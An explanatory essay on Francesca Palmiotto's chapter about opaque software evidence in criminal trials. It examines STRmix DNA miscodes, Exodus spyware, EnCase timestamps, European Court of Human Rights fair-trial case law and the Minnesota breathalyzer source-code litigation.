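# Francesca Palmiotto's "The Black Box on Trial": algorithmic opacity and the right to a fair trial

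## What is the chapter about, and how can software produce faulty evidence that no one notices?

"The Black Box on Trial" is a book chapter by the legal scholar Francesca Palmiotto about software-generated evidence in criminal trials. Algorithmic opacity is the inability to know how software reached its output, either because someone withholds the information or because nobody can understand it. Palmiotto argues that this opacity may leave the defence unable to test the output, a power that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects as part of a fair trial.

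The chapter is on pages 49 to 70 of *Algorithmic Governance and Governance of Algorithms*, a Springer collection edited by Martin Ebers and Marta Cantero Gamito. The e-book came out in October 2020 with a copyright date of 2021. Palmiotto was then a doctoral researcher at the European University Institute in Florence, and later reworked the chapter into the second chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of criminal trials* (2023). According to IE University's profile, Palmiotto has held a postdoctoral post at the Hertie School in Berlin, has been an assistant professor of law at IE since 2024, and joined the board of trustees of Fair Trials Europe, which campaigns for the rights of defendants, in 2025.

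The chapter is behind Springer's paywall, and the thesis is under embargo until 2027. Palmiotto makes much the same case in two shorter texts that are free to read: a blog post, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Challenge to the Rights of the Defense* (September 2019), and a working paper for a Maastricht workshop, *Regulating Algorithmic Opacity in Criminal Proceedings* (2020).

### Advice for officials, evidence for courts

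Palmiotto uses a textbook definition of an algorithm: a well-defined procedure that turns an input into an output. Because this covers nearly everything a computer does, Palmiotto sorts the algorithms used in criminal justice by purpose.

Some algorithms inform a human decision. COMPAS, the best known of these decision-support algorithms, estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, and American judges have used it as an aid in sentencing. Durham police in England developed a comparable tool, HART, with Cambridge University. It used machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data, to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. In 2020, HART was the only predictive tool of this kind that Palmiotto had identified in Europe.

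Palmiotto's main concern is algorithmic evidence, meaning evidence obtained or produced by running software. Such evidence bears on whether a person did what the prosecution alleges, whereas a COMPAS score bears on what to do with that person. Palmiotto considers algorithmic evidence so common that European proceedings without any algorithm are now the exception.

Evidence from software comes in two forms. Computer-derived evidence is existing digital data, such as messages, documents or GPS positions, which forensic software extracts from a device or service. Computer-generated evidence is a new result that software calculates from an input, such as a breath-alcohol reading from a breath sample or a match statistic from a DNA trace. Palmiotto leaves aside cases where the program itself is under investigation, as when the European Commission had to show how Google's search ranking favoured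 Google's own shopping service. In those cases, the prosecuting side needs to see inside software that the accused usually holds.

The chapter uses an invented murder case to show how many kinds of algorithmic evidence one investigation can contain. Tea, who lives in Maastricht, asks Alexa to wake her at nine on a Saturday. Her friend Linda sends her location through WhatsApp, and Tea gets directions from Siri. She stops at a petrol station and uses Apple Pay because her wallet is empty. She leaves Linda at about seven in the evening, turns on her heating from an app, asks Siri for a toll-free route home, and notices a large landfill as she drives past. A few days later the police find Linda's body there, and Tea is the suspect.

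Investigators could use forensic software to copy the contents of Tea's phone, and because the crime is so serious, a judge might even allow them to use malware to tap the phone or reach encrypted data. This evidence would be computer-derived. They could also obtain computer-generated evidence for the prosecution by using a DNA program to analyse traces from the scene and a facial recognition program to try to identify a figure on the landfill's security cameras.

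The distinction affects how anyone might catch a mistake. If an extraction tool garbles a message, the phone may still hold the original for comparison. A DNA statistic has no original, so the only way to check it is to run another calculation. The distinction is less clear for GPS positions, which Palmiotto classes as computer-derived evidence even though a phone has to calculate them from satellite signals before a tool can extract them.

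### How a flaw gets from the program into the evidence

Palmiotto explains that a program's output depends on the input and on the procedure that processes it, so an error in either, or in how they fit together, can change the output. When the output is evidence, the error can damage its legality, validity or accuracy.

Palmiotto calls such a flaw a "miscode", a word developers of DNA software already used for their own programming errors. In the working paper, Palmiotto mentions that the chapter divides miscodes into three kinds but does not name them there, so equating them with legality, validity and accuracy would be a guess.

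Faulty software evidence can go unnoticed partly because non-specialists expect computers to be objective and precise. Courts can share this expectation. Andrea Roth's article *Machine Testimony* describes an American appeal in which the prosecution relied on a digital pin on a map. The judges accepted that a pin placed by a person would have been a classic out-of-court assertion, but they treated this one as akin to physical evidence because software had placed it.

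The other part concerns the errors themselves. Taylor, Bright and Buckleton (2017), in a commentary on the law review article *A “Source” of Error*, sort programming errors by how visible they are. Most make a program crash or return nothing, which does no harm in court because there is no result to present. Some produce an impossible value, such as a probability greater than one, which an analyst can spot. The rest are dangerous because they produce a plausible but wrong number.

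Palmiotto gives three real examples, and they fit the three kinds of damage fairly well.

### Exodus: evidence that the law forbids

In March 2019, researchers from Security Without Borders and the news site Motherboard exposed Exodus, spyware for smartphones. Palmiotto recounts how it hid inside harmless-looking apps in the Google and Apple stores and infected the phones of hundreds of people in Italy. The Android version could retrieve browsing history and WhatsApp media, record phone calls, take pictures and read the phone's GPS position. Suspicion fell on eSurv, a company that had won an Italian police tender for an interception system in 2017.

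Italian law has allowed investigators to use malware under certain conditions since 2017. A judge must authorise the hacking of a specific device. The malware must check that it has infected the right phone and keep that phone secure. It may remotely activate only the microphone, and the operators must remove it afterwards. According to Palmiotto, Exodus met none of the technical conditions. It had no working check on its targets, it left phones open to other attackers, it had many prohibited functions, and nobody ever removed it.

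Data from such a tool can be perfectly true. A message that Exodus copied may read exactly as it did on the phone, and nothing in its wording would reveal that the police had no right to it. (The open door for other attackers is a partial exception, since an intruder might also have altered what was on the phone.)

It is less certain that the police ever used Exodus than the working paper suggests. Palmiotto called this "still unclear" in the 2019 post, but in 2020 flatly described Exodus as malware that Italian law enforcement used for hacking, then wrote a few pages later that the evidence was "(potentially)" illegal. The example shows what an unlawful tool looks like but does not establish that a court relied on one.

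### EnCase: a faithful copy of a false time

Investigators around the world use the forensic program EnCase to collect data from computers, including timestamps, which record when someone created, opened or changed a file. Timestamps can place a suspect at a keyboard or help clear them. Palmiotto cites a 2006 article by Eric Van Buskirk and Vincent Liu, who found that someone could change all timestamps without detection by using an undocumented Windows system call, a low-level command to the operating system.

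On that description, EnCase could work without error and still report a false time, because the timestamp on the disk was already false. The evidence would be an exact copy but invalid as proof of when anything happened. This weakness has been demonstrated and was already old by 2020, but Palmiotto does not link it to a defendant harmed by a doctored timestamp.

### STRmix: a plausible number that was wrong

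The best-documented example is STRmix, a program that laboratories in Australia, New Zealand, North America and Europe use to interpret DNA. Crime-scene samples often contain DNA from several people, and STRmix weighs two explanations of the mixture: that the person of interest contributed to it (Hp), or that they did not (Hd). It reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA profile | Hp) / P(DNA profile | Hd)

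A ratio of one million means that the observed profile is a million times more probable if the person contributed than if they did not. A ratio of one favours neither side.

Palmiotto writes that in 2015 a partial inspection of the source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built, revealed errors that "reduced the probability" of a match with the defendant. The developers' records contradict nearly all of this. According to a statement from STRmix (2016), Queensland Health raised the main error with Forensic Science South Australia in December 2014, and a corrected version went out within a week. Taylor and colleagues, who develop STRmix, add that examining the program's output revealed the fault, as it has for every miscode they know of in STRmix. They were correcting Christian Chessman, whose article Palmiotto relied on. Palmiotto's sentence, taken literally, also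 gets the direction of the error wrong. In the recalculations that STRmix reported, the correction lowered the figure, so the faulty version had overstated the case against the defendant.

The error occurred only under an unusual combination of circumstances. The analyst had to treat the sample as a mixture from three or four people, including someone already known (such as a victim), the person of interest, and at least one unknown person. It also had to be possible for the unknown person to have the same profile as the known person. This tended to happen when the analyst assumed more contributors than the sample required. The developers had thought the combination very unlikely and had not specifically tested it.

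Forensic Science South Australia reviewed about 17,000 calculations and found 15, roughly one in 1,100, that met the conditions and moved in the defendant's favour when recalculated. It reissued five statements containing six likelihood ratios. New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research selected seven of about 3,700 profiles for review and reissued nothing. STRmix published the six South Australian ratios as logarithms, which convert approximately as follows.

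| Likelihood ratio, faulty version | Likelihood ratio, corrected version | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 13 million | 500,000 | 25 |
| 16 billion | 2 billion | 8 |

The largest drop, from 13 million to half a million, probably mattered least to a jury, since both numbers are overwhelming. The change in the second row is more interesting because weak support for the prosecution became no support at all. Some of the differences are noise, because STRmix uses random sampling and its results vary slightly between runs.

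The South Australian count includes only calculations that moved in the defendant's favour, so it is not evidence that the error always disadvantaged defendants, and the developers expected that it could favour either side. The count also omits Queensland, where the problem came to light. An entry in Queensland Health's *Disclosure Log 2016-2017* records a freelance journalist's request for documents on "60 affected cases", including 24 with a new likelihood ratio. The log does not confirm the journalist's numbers, but they are consistent with a remark in STRmix's *summary of miscodes* that very few changed results occurred outside Queensland.

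That summary, which the developers last updated in May 2024, lists fifteen coding faults that affected reported likelihood ratios. Most had small effects, but they show how errors can go unnoticed. Early versions seeded their random number generator by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and one in the morning the hour is zero, so every calculation that began then used the same seed, zero. Another fault arose when the number of iterations in a run exceeded about 2.15 billion, the largest number the program could store. Usually the run failed with an error message, but occasionally it finished with a wrong answer, which could exclude someone whose DNA was in the sample. The developers had fixed this fault years earlier, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient.

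STRmix's early miscodes are not known to have led to a false match or a retrial in Australia or New Zealand. Unnoticed software faults did cause serious harm in the case of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system. openDemocracy reports that Horizon showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and that 736 sub-postmasters and sub-postmistresses were prosecuted between 2000 and 2014 because courts believed the system over the people. A court later found around 30 main "bugs, errors and defects" in Horizon, and the Court of Appeal had overturned 72 convictions by the time of openDemocracy's report. The case also shows a gap in Palmiotto's scheme, which ties the quality of computer-derived evidence to the tool that extracts it. Even if an investigator had extracted Horizon's records flawlessly, the accounts would already have been wrong.

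### What keeps the defence from looking

An error that produces a plausible number will surface only if someone looks for it, and opacity discourages people from looking. Palmiotto starts from a classification by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who traced opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and systems that even experts struggle to interpret. Palmiotto regroups these into barriers to access (trade secrets, state secrecy and other people's privacy rights) and barriers to understanding (technical illiteracy and uninterpretable systems).

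Defendants can have almost no access to information about the software used to obtain evidence against them. Palmiotto thinks a defendant facing evidence from Exodus would probably not have been able to learn what kind of software the police had used or which company had made it. The public learned about Exodus from journalists and security researchers.

They can also be partial, which is easier to overlook. Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing before the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The judges found no violation of his rights, because he knew which factors the program considered and could check his own answers. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the court never addressed his inability to check how much each answer counted towards his score. The company that made COMPAS kept that as a trade secret. COMPAS is a decision-support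 tool, but a defendant could likewise be able to check the input to a DNA statistic without being able to see the procedure that produced it.

Even if the company hands everything over, the defendant has thousands of lines of code and a lawyer who cannot read them. Palmiotto cites an interview in which the Italian legal scholar Giovanni Ziccardi warned that lawyers in practice cannot challenge evidence from police hacking because they lack the knowledge. In principle, a defendant with enough money can solve this by hiring an expert.

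Having an expert examine the software may not be enough when it uses machine learning. Conventional software follows a fixed model that its designers know. In a machine-learning system, the code may be clear and the data open to inspection, but the way they interact is hard to understand. The Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles* also separates secrecy from complexity. Trade secrets may restrict access to a system, but even without them, the model's complexity may be a major challenge for the defendant.

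Palmiotto's cases support this last barrier less well than the others. Exodus, EnCase and STRmix are all conventional programs. The working paper's closest example of a machine-learning system producing bad evidence is a brief mention of research showing that facial recognition may be less accurate for Black people.

STRmix does, however, show that software can be hard to understand even without machine learning. Its developers wrote the code themselves, yet Taylor and colleagues still consider it "nearly impossible" to find subtle errors by reading it. They find them by comparing the program's results with a known answer, often one they have worked out by hand, and only then turn to the relevant code. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) reports the same pattern across the DNA software its authors have worked with. Testing, use or a repeat calculation first turned up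 an odd result, and reading the code then helped to explain it. A defendant who receives only the source code has less to go on than the developers had when they missed the error.

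## What does Article 6 require when the evidence comes from software?

Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair trial to anyone facing a criminal charge. The European Court of Human Rights decides for itself what counts as a criminal charge. Palmiotto explains that the Court considers how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is and how severe the penalty could be. The protection starts when the authorities notify someone of an allegation, or when their suspicion has already substantially affected that person. It continues through sentencing and any appeal.

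Article 6(1) sets out the general right to a fair and public hearing. Article 6(3) lists minimum rights for the accused, including the rights to have adequate time and facilities to prepare a defence, in point (b), and to examine prosecution witnesses or have a lawyer do so, in point (d).

The Court has developed several overlapping rules from these texts. Proceedings must be adversarial, so each side can see and comment on the other's evidence. Equality of arms means each side can present its case without a substantial disadvantage. The right to confrontation, tied to Article 6(3)(d), lets the accused examine and test the evidence against them.

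Suppose a prosecutor relies on a breath-alcohol reading. If the defence receives the printout and can comment on it, the hearing is adversarial in at least a basic sense. If the prosecutor can call the manufacturer's engineers while the defence can find nobody who knows the machine, equality of arms is in doubt. If neither side can find out how the machine calculated the result, they are equal, but the accused still cannot test the reading.

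### The argument in four steps

Palmiotto's case that opacity threatens a fair trial comes down to this:

1. An accused person must be able to test whether the evidence against them is true and reliable.
2. This right covers evidence from software, because "witness" has a broad meaning under the Convention.
3. Testing such evidence requires knowing how the software works.
4. Algorithmic opacity keeps the defence from knowing this, so it can breach Article 6.

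### Is there a right to test the evidence?

Palmiotto relies on the European Court of Human Rights' *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011), which dealt with two English trials. Al-Khawaja, a doctor, was charged with indecently assaulting two women. One of them, S.T., died before the trial, and the judge let the jury hear her statement. Tahery was tried for a stabbing. The only person who claimed to have seen him do it, T., was too frightened to testify, so the jury heard T.'s statement instead.

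The Court held that accused people must be able to test the truthfulness and reliability of the evidence against them by having witnesses "orally examined in [their] presence". Palmiotto repeats the rule but leaves out the end of the sentence, about oral examination, which is impossible with a program. Applying the rule's purpose without its method is a reasonable extension, but the judgment does not make it.

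The British government objected that untested evidence can be perfectly reliable, and that it would be arbitrary to exclude it merely because it is important. The same objection applies to software, since a well-tested DNA program may deserve more trust than any eyewitness. The Court replied that convincing evidence can look very different after a searching examination, and that if the accused has no means of challenging the evidence, its apparent reliability does not make the trial fair. This reply also fits software well, because STRmix's coding errors produced plausible numbers.

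On another point the Court gave ground. Its earlier case law suggested that a conviction was automatically unfair if it rested solely or decisively on a witness whom the defence could never question. *Al-Khawaja* replaced this with a test in three steps:

- Was there a good reason for the witness's absence?
- Was the untested statement the sole or decisive evidence?
- If so, did counterbalancing safeguards, meaning procedural measures that make up for a limit on the defence, keep the trial fair as a whole?

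Al-Khawaja lost because, although S.T.'s statement was decisive, she had promptly told two friends about the assault, and the other woman gave a very similar account in court, where the defence could question her. Tahery won because nobody except T. had seen who stabbed the victim. Tahery could deny the charge himself, and the judge had carefully warned the jury about T.'s statement, but the Court found that this did not make up for being unable to question T. In *Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2015), the Court made the test more flexible still. The lack of a good reason for a witness's absence weighs heavily, but is no longer enough by itself to make a trial unfair.

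### Can software be a witness?

Palmiotto would apply Article 6(3)(d) to algorithmic evidence that could serve "to a material degree" as the basis for a conviction. To support this, Palmiotto cites *Georgios Papageorgiou v. Greece* (2003), where the Court considered access to original documents and computer files under that provision. Palmiotto also relies on Andrea Roth's argument in *Machine Testimony* that machines resemble witnesses because "they make claims relied upon by factfinders for their truth". Roth thinks that if a jury can rely on a DNA statistic as it would on a person's word, the defence should be able to challenge it in the same way.

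One could object that a person always runs the program, and that the defence can question that analyst or police officer. Cross-examination also exists partly to expose witnesses who bear a grudge or lie to protect a friend, and a program can do neither.

Palmiotto replies with an example from Minnesota, where drivers demanded the source code of the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, a breath-alcohol machine, arguing that its report in effect testified against them. Questioning the operator would show whether that person had followed the procedure, but not whether the machine had measured the breath sample correctly. Nor has the Strasbourg Court ever worried only about lying. In a passage that *Al-Khawaja* quotes from an older case, it warned that statements against an accused may be "designedly untruthful or simply erroneous", and software can certainly produce erroneous ones.

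Whether software evidence is labelled a "witness" may matter less than Palmiotto suggests. Under *Al-Khawaja*, Article 6(3)(d) is one aspect of the fair hearing that Article 6(1) guarantees. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights examined data from a messaging server under Article 6(1) without asking whether the data were a witness.

Still, the defence loses some protection if the software does not count as a witness. The Strasbourg judges check for themselves whether there was a good reason for a witness's absence. But when the authorities withhold evidence in the public interest, the judges generally let the national courts decide whether secrecy was necessary and look only at the safeguards.

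Equality of arms alone would give the defence even less. If a company keeps its code from everyone, the prosecutor knows no more about it than the defendant. The prosecutor may have the advantage of support from the laboratory's experts, but how much this helps will vary from case to case. The duty to disclose evidence is also limited. It covers all potentially relevant material in the authorities' possession, including material they never examined, but they may never have had a private company's source code. Palmiotto's conclusion therefore depends on the broader requirement in Article 6(1) that the accused have a genuine opportunity to challenge the evidence.

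### Does testing require a look inside?

According to Palmiotto, analysis of the Intoxilyzer's code in Minnesota showed that power surges and mobile phones could cause errors that the machine failed to detect, and that its self-tests were defective.

Any expert in breath testing could make Palmiotto's other criticism of the machine without seeing its code. The Intoxilyzer measures alcohol in breath and multiplies by 2,100 to estimate alcohol in blood, but the true ratio of blood alcohol to breath alcohol varies between people. For someone whose ratio is 1,800, the machine overstates blood alcohol by a factor of 2,100/1,800, or about 1.17. A true level of 0.070 would read as 0.082, which is over Minnesota's limit of 0.08 for drivers.

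The third step of the argument is therefore too strong if it means that the defence must always see the source code. It is more defensible to say that the defence needs enough information to find out whether the software could have gone wrong in its own case. Examining the code may also reveal little. In 2012, the Minnesota Supreme Court still accepted the machine's alcohol readings as reliable after experts had examined its code.

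### When does opacity make a trial unfair?

Palmiotto claims only that opacity can breach Article 6, and the Strasbourg Court's usual approach would not support a stronger claim. The Court does not decide which evidence national courts may admit, and it judges the proceedings as a whole. The right to disclosure is also limited, since a state may withhold evidence to protect national security, police methods or another person's rights, provided that the restriction is strictly necessary and the courts compensate for the difficulty it causes the defence. Courts may also expect the defence to give specific reasons for requesting disclosure, which is difficult for a defendant who suspects a flaw in a program they are not allowed to see.

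*Yalçınkaya* is the best test of how far this protects a defendant. Turkish authorities blamed the July 2016 coup attempt on the cleric Fethullah Gülen's movement, and prosecuted thousands of people for using ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The intelligence agency, MİT, had obtained data from ByLock's server in Lithuania in early 2016. The Turkish courts accepted MİT's finding that only members of the movement used the app, and treated using it as enough to prove membership of an armed terrorist organisation. Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher from Kayseri, said he had never heard of ByLock.

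He asked for the raw server data and for independent experts to examine it. The Turkish courts answered neither request. The appeal court asked investigators for the content of his messages and the names of his contacts, but it ruled before receiving them, and they reached the file only after his conviction was final. He also pointed to inconsistencies between the user lists MİT had issued, and argued that for about two years anyone could download ByLock from public app stores. The courts did not address these points either.

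The European Court of Human Rights had some doubts about how MİT had looked after the data, because the agency had kept them for months without independent oversight, but the Court did not find that the data were wrong. Internet traffic and phone records also indicated that Yalçınkaya had connected to ByLock, and the judges saw too little reason to reject that finding.

The Strasbourg judges also did not hold that Yalçınkaya should have received the raw data. The Turkish government told them that the file mixed the records of more than a hundred thousand users and was unreadable without special software. The judges accepted that there may have been legitimate reasons to withhold it. But no Turkish court had given Yalçınkaya those reasons, so he never had a chance to dispute them.

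The trial was unfair because the courts did so little to make up for the secrecy. If the defence cannot test evidence directly, the national courts must give it "the most searching scrutiny", a phrase that also appears in *Al-Khawaja*. The Turkish courts had not explained the refusal, responded to the request for experts or let Yalçınkaya comment on his own decrypted messages. The traffic records could not make up for the untested server data. They indicated that he had connected to ByLock, but the conviction depended on the claim that only members of the movement used it, which also came largely from the server data. The Court found a breach of Article 6(1) by sixteen votes to one (European Court of Human Rights, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences*, 2023).

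*Yalçınkaya* supports Palmiotto's conclusion, but for different reasons. It treats opacity as a reason for national judges to work harder, and lets them withhold the evidence if they do. It also creates no special rule for software. The judges accepted that electronic evidence is easier to alter and harder for courts to assess, but said this calls for neither stricter nor more lenient safeguards.

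The ByLock case is very different from one involving a DNA program. The server data were computer-derived evidence, and the obstacle to challenging them was state secrecy. The Turkish courts had also interpreted the offence so broadly that the Court found a separate breach of Article 7, which forbids punishment without law. A defendant facing a well-defined charge and a single doubtful number would have a less extreme case.

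### Rulings since Yalçınkaya

The European Court of Human Rights' *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye* (2025) applied the same reasoning to 239 more people. The Turkish government argued that these defendants, unlike Yalçınkaya, had received detailed reports on their use of ByLock, some including decrypted messages. The judges replied that access to the reports did not resolve the issue, and found a breach of Article 6(1) by six votes to one. The ruling is useful to anyone facing a DNA statistic, because the defence in such cases often receives a laboratory's report. TRNEWS's *The European Court of Human Rights December 16, 2025 Judgments on Türkiye* (2025) describes further ByLock judgments covering 2,420 applications.

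The next rulings may concern EncroChat and Sky ECC, two encrypted phone networks. Fair Trials and the European Criminal Bar Association's *Gert Raal Margus Reudolph v. Estonia Joint Written Intervention* (2026) explains that French investigators gained access to the communications of all the networks' users and shared the results abroad. In *A.L. and E.J. v. France* (2024), the Strasbourg Court rejected applications from two EncroChat users because they had not first tried the remedies available in France. The Court notified the Norwegian government of *Isha v. Norway*, a case about Sky ECC, in May 2026.

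Some national judges have gone further than *Yalçınkaya*, in which the European Court of Human Rights did not treat access to raw data as essential. According to VICE's *Sky ECC*, a court in Valencia acquitted every defendant in a large cocaine case because the defence could not obtain the raw Sky ECC data. Without the original files and technical records, the defence could not check whether messages were missing or altered.

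The European Court of Human Rights has apparently not yet ruled on a conviction that rests on a result calculated by opaque software. Its *Article 6 Criminal* page lists rulings that the Court has selected for its case-law guide, and none of the latest fifty, dated October 2023 to November 2026, is about such evidence.

### A DNA statistic from closed software

To see how the *Al-Khawaja* steps might work in such a case, suppose a man is on trial for a stabbing. The knife handle carries a mixture of several people's DNA, and a program reports a likelihood ratio of 10,000 in favour of his having contributed to it. The company that sells the program refuses to reveal the code. The only other evidence comes from a neighbour who saw a man of similar build.

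The trial court would first need a good reason for keeping the program closed. The company resembles the frightened witness, who could speak but will not. *Al-Khawaja* requires judges to check that such a fear has objective grounds and to consider alternatives, such as letting the witness testify behind a screen. Similarly, the court would question whether disclosure would really harm the company, and then consider letting a defence expert inspect the program in confidence. A machine-learning system that nobody can interpret is more like the dead witness, since a court order cannot produce an explanation. The comparison with S.T.'s death is imperfect, however, because a laboratory chooses its software.

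The statistic is almost certainly decisive, which in *Al-Khawaja* means likely to determine the outcome. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that he contributed to the DNA on the knife at 1 to 1,000. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the DNA evidence:

10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10, or 10 to 1 that he did.

If a miscode had overstated the ratio by a factor of 25, the largest error among the six South Australian results from STRmix, the correct ratio would be 400:

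400 × 1/1,000 = 0.4, or 5 to 2 that he did not.

These numbers are invented, and courts rarely put numbers on the other evidence, but the example shows how an error nobody can see could decide the case.

One safeguard is that the defence can question the laboratory's analyst. But the analyst, much like the police officer who took T.'s statement, can explain how the evidence was produced but not whether it is true. A warning to the jury was not enough to make Tahery's trial fair. If a second laboratory analysed the same data with independently written software and got the same result, that would be much stronger support, closer to the other woman's testimony against Al-Khawaja.

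If the judge refused the defence both the code and an independent examination without giving reasons, and the jury convicted after a warning, *Tahery* and *Yalçınkaya* both suggest a breach. If a defence expert inspected the program in confidence and the court answered the expert's criticisms, the trial would probably be fair even though the defendant never saw the code. The result is harder to predict if the judge gave careful reasons but let the defence see only the developer's own test results. Much would then depend on whether those tests covered mixtures like the one on the knife.

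## What would let a defendant challenge algorithmic evidence?

Proposals for dealing with opaque software usually call for transparency or explanation. Transparency means access to a program's inner workings, such as its source code. An explanation describes in understandable terms how the program got from a particular input to a particular result. Palmiotto thinks a criminal trial needs more than either. The right to confrontation depends on procedural rules that help the defence obtain information and find someone who can interpret it, while protecting other people's rights and keeping the trial reasonably short.

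Transparency alone does little for a defendant who cannot read code. An explanation is easier to follow, but it usually comes from the developer or the laboratory, and the defendant has to take it on trust. A laboratory could clearly explain how its software arrives at a likelihood ratio of 10,000, and the explanation would sound just as convincing if a coding error had inflated the number.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, tries to measure how much access to evidence matters, using 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in fields from hiring to criminal justice. Among the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those without access won 1 of 11. The four people who received a detailed explanation but no access all lost.

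The distinction between hearing a reason and being able to check it is sound, but these figures add little support for it. Stewart concedes that lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and that judges may grant access more readily when a claim is already strong. One person did all the coding, and the number of cases without access that had ended is 11 in one of the paper's tables and 13 in another. Stewart also counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so it is unsurprising that they did well.

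### Eight tools

In 2019, Palmiotto suggested five ways to close the defence's knowledge gap: source code, documentation, written answers about how the machine works, questioning its operator, and testimony from its programmers. A footnote in the 2020 working paper adds independent validation, certificates and reverse engineering. Palmiotto does not compare these tools, although they serve quite different purposes.

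| Tool | What it gives the defence | Flaw it could reveal | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Access | A programming error, or a function the law forbids | Expert time; conflict with trade secrets |
| Documentation | Access and some understanding | Use on samples the software cannot handle | Cheap, but omits faults the developer has not noticed |
| Written answers | Access and understanding | Hidden assumptions and known faults | Somebody has to know what to ask |
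| Questioning the operator | Access to what happened in this case | A wrong input or a skipped step | Cheap, but few operators know how the program calculates |
| Programmers' testimony | Understanding | Questionable design choices | Takes programmers' time, and they may defend their own work |
| Independent validation | Neither, but outsiders test the software for everyone | Frequent errors under the conditions tested | Expensive, though one study can serve many cases |
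| Certification | Neither, but an outside body vouches for the software | Failure to meet a legal or technical standard | Can go out of date with an update |
| Reverse engineering | Access without the company's help | Hidden functions, like those of Exodus | Slow, skilled work that a licence may forbid |

Letting the defence rerun the program with a changed input would also help. Stewart calls this counterfactual interrogation and designed it mainly for disputes that have not reached court, such as a rejected job application, but it would suit a DNA case well. The STRmix error tended to occur when the analyst assumed too many contributors, so a defence expert could have rerun the sample with one fewer and checked whether the ratio changed. A change would give the expert something to ask about, though it would not prove a fault, because the number of contributors legitimately affects the result.

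Roth (2024) suggests in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that this kind of tinkering may matter as much as seeing the code. The company behind TrueAllele, a rival to STRmix, already lets defendants use its program for a limited time, without the source code. With other programs, the defence can struggle even to get a copy. Roth reports that some training courses, including those on the phone data extraction tool Cellebrite, are closed to anyone outside law enforcement, and that some academics have in effect been unable to get research licences for forensic software.

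Nearly all of these tools assume that the defence has an expert. In the working paper, Palmiotto asks how defendants can obtain expert knowledge as well as information, and the 2023 thesis calls for access to both. In the United States, defendants already have a right to an expert where one is critical to their case. Roth cites a proposal by the legal scholar David Sklansky to go further and treat access to experts as a central part of the right to confrontation. This seems right for software, because a lawyer who can cross-examine an eyewitness unaided cannot do much to challenge a program without an expert.

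### What the Minnesota drivers got for their source code

Palmiotto uses the litigation over the Intoxilyzer 5000EN breath test to show what defendants can achieve with access to code. But the Minnesota Supreme Court ruling that settled the dispute, *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings in Implied Consent Matters* (2012), is much less favourable to the defence than the working paper suggests.

The dispute began in 2006, when a driver, Dale Underdahl, asked for the machine's complete source code to find out whether it had affected his result. The state resisted, lost in the Supreme Court in 2007 and gave him the code. MPR News' *Court allows challenge to breathalyzer's reliability* (2009) reports that two years later the court set a stricter rule for people facing criminal charges, who could have the code only if they showed that it would help their defence. Timothy Brunner had produced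 evidence of this, but Underdahl, this time in a criminal case, had not.

By then, asking for the code had become a standard tactic. Judges granted requests in more than 4,200 cases. In 2010 the Supreme Court assigned the disputes to a single trial judge, who heard the experts that December.

The code was more than 1,113 pages long. One defence expert, Timothy Black, travelled to Kentucky and spent six and a half hours examining it, including time for notes. Reading all of it would have left him about 21 seconds a page, so he concentrated on the parts he suspected. He reported that the machine's self-tests were very limited, that it could not detect drifting voltage, and that its radio interference detector missed the frequencies mobile phones use.

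These are essentially the failures Palmiotto says the code review revealed. The trial judge found that none of them made the alcohol readings unreliable. Black had documented little of his testing and had no data showing that voltage drift changed a result. A phone could interfere only if it was very close to the machine, and operators could keep phones away.

The drivers' own code reviewers hurt their case more. The drivers had hired Computer Forensic Services to analyse the code, and the company concluded that the machine gave valid measurements and worked as designed. The state then called the company's vice-president as a witness.

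The drivers did establish one fault. The machine normally needed at least 1.1 litres of breath, but when someone blew very hard, a new version of the software raised the minimum to about 1.8 litres and could then reject a good sample as "deficient". Minnesota treats a failure to give adequate samples as a refusal to take the test, and a driver who refuses can lose their licence for at least a year. State laboratory staff had been discussing that version with the manufacturer since 2006, and had run their own breath tests to see when it rejected good samples.

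In June 2012, the Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's three main rulings, a result that Denning (2013), in *Breath Tests*, sums up as "The State mostly won". The first ruling was that numerical readings were reliable. The second was that a report of a deficient sample was not reliable unless other evidence showed that the software had not caused the report. The third was that drivers with numerical readings could not raise the alleged code defects again at their individual trials, although they could still argue that the operator had made a mistake, or return to court with new evidence about the code.

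Three justices dissented because they thought a driver could hardly question an officer about keeping phones away without being able to ask why it mattered. The majority replied that experts could still testify about the effects of phones, but not about the code's failure to detect them. The majority's argument is stronger on this point, but the dissent also worried that finding a machine generally reliable can stop a jury from hearing why it might have been wrong in a particular case. The standard of proof makes this worse, because the state could keep the alleged defects from every jury by showing only that the readings were more likely than not to be reliable.

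A driver close to the limit had better arguments that did not require the code. One concerns the fixed ratio of 2,100 to 1 that the machine uses to convert breath alcohol to blood alcohol. For the driver in the earlier example, whose true ratio was 1,800 to 1, a reading of 0.080 would mean a blood level of about 0.069. For someone with a ratio of 2,400 to 1, it would mean about 0.091, so the machine understates some drivers' blood alcohol. The court did not discuss the ratio in its 2012 ruling. Challenging the ratio would be a weak defence in Minnesota, because state law defines alcohol concentration by breath as well as by blood, and a driver can break the breath limit whatever their blood contains.

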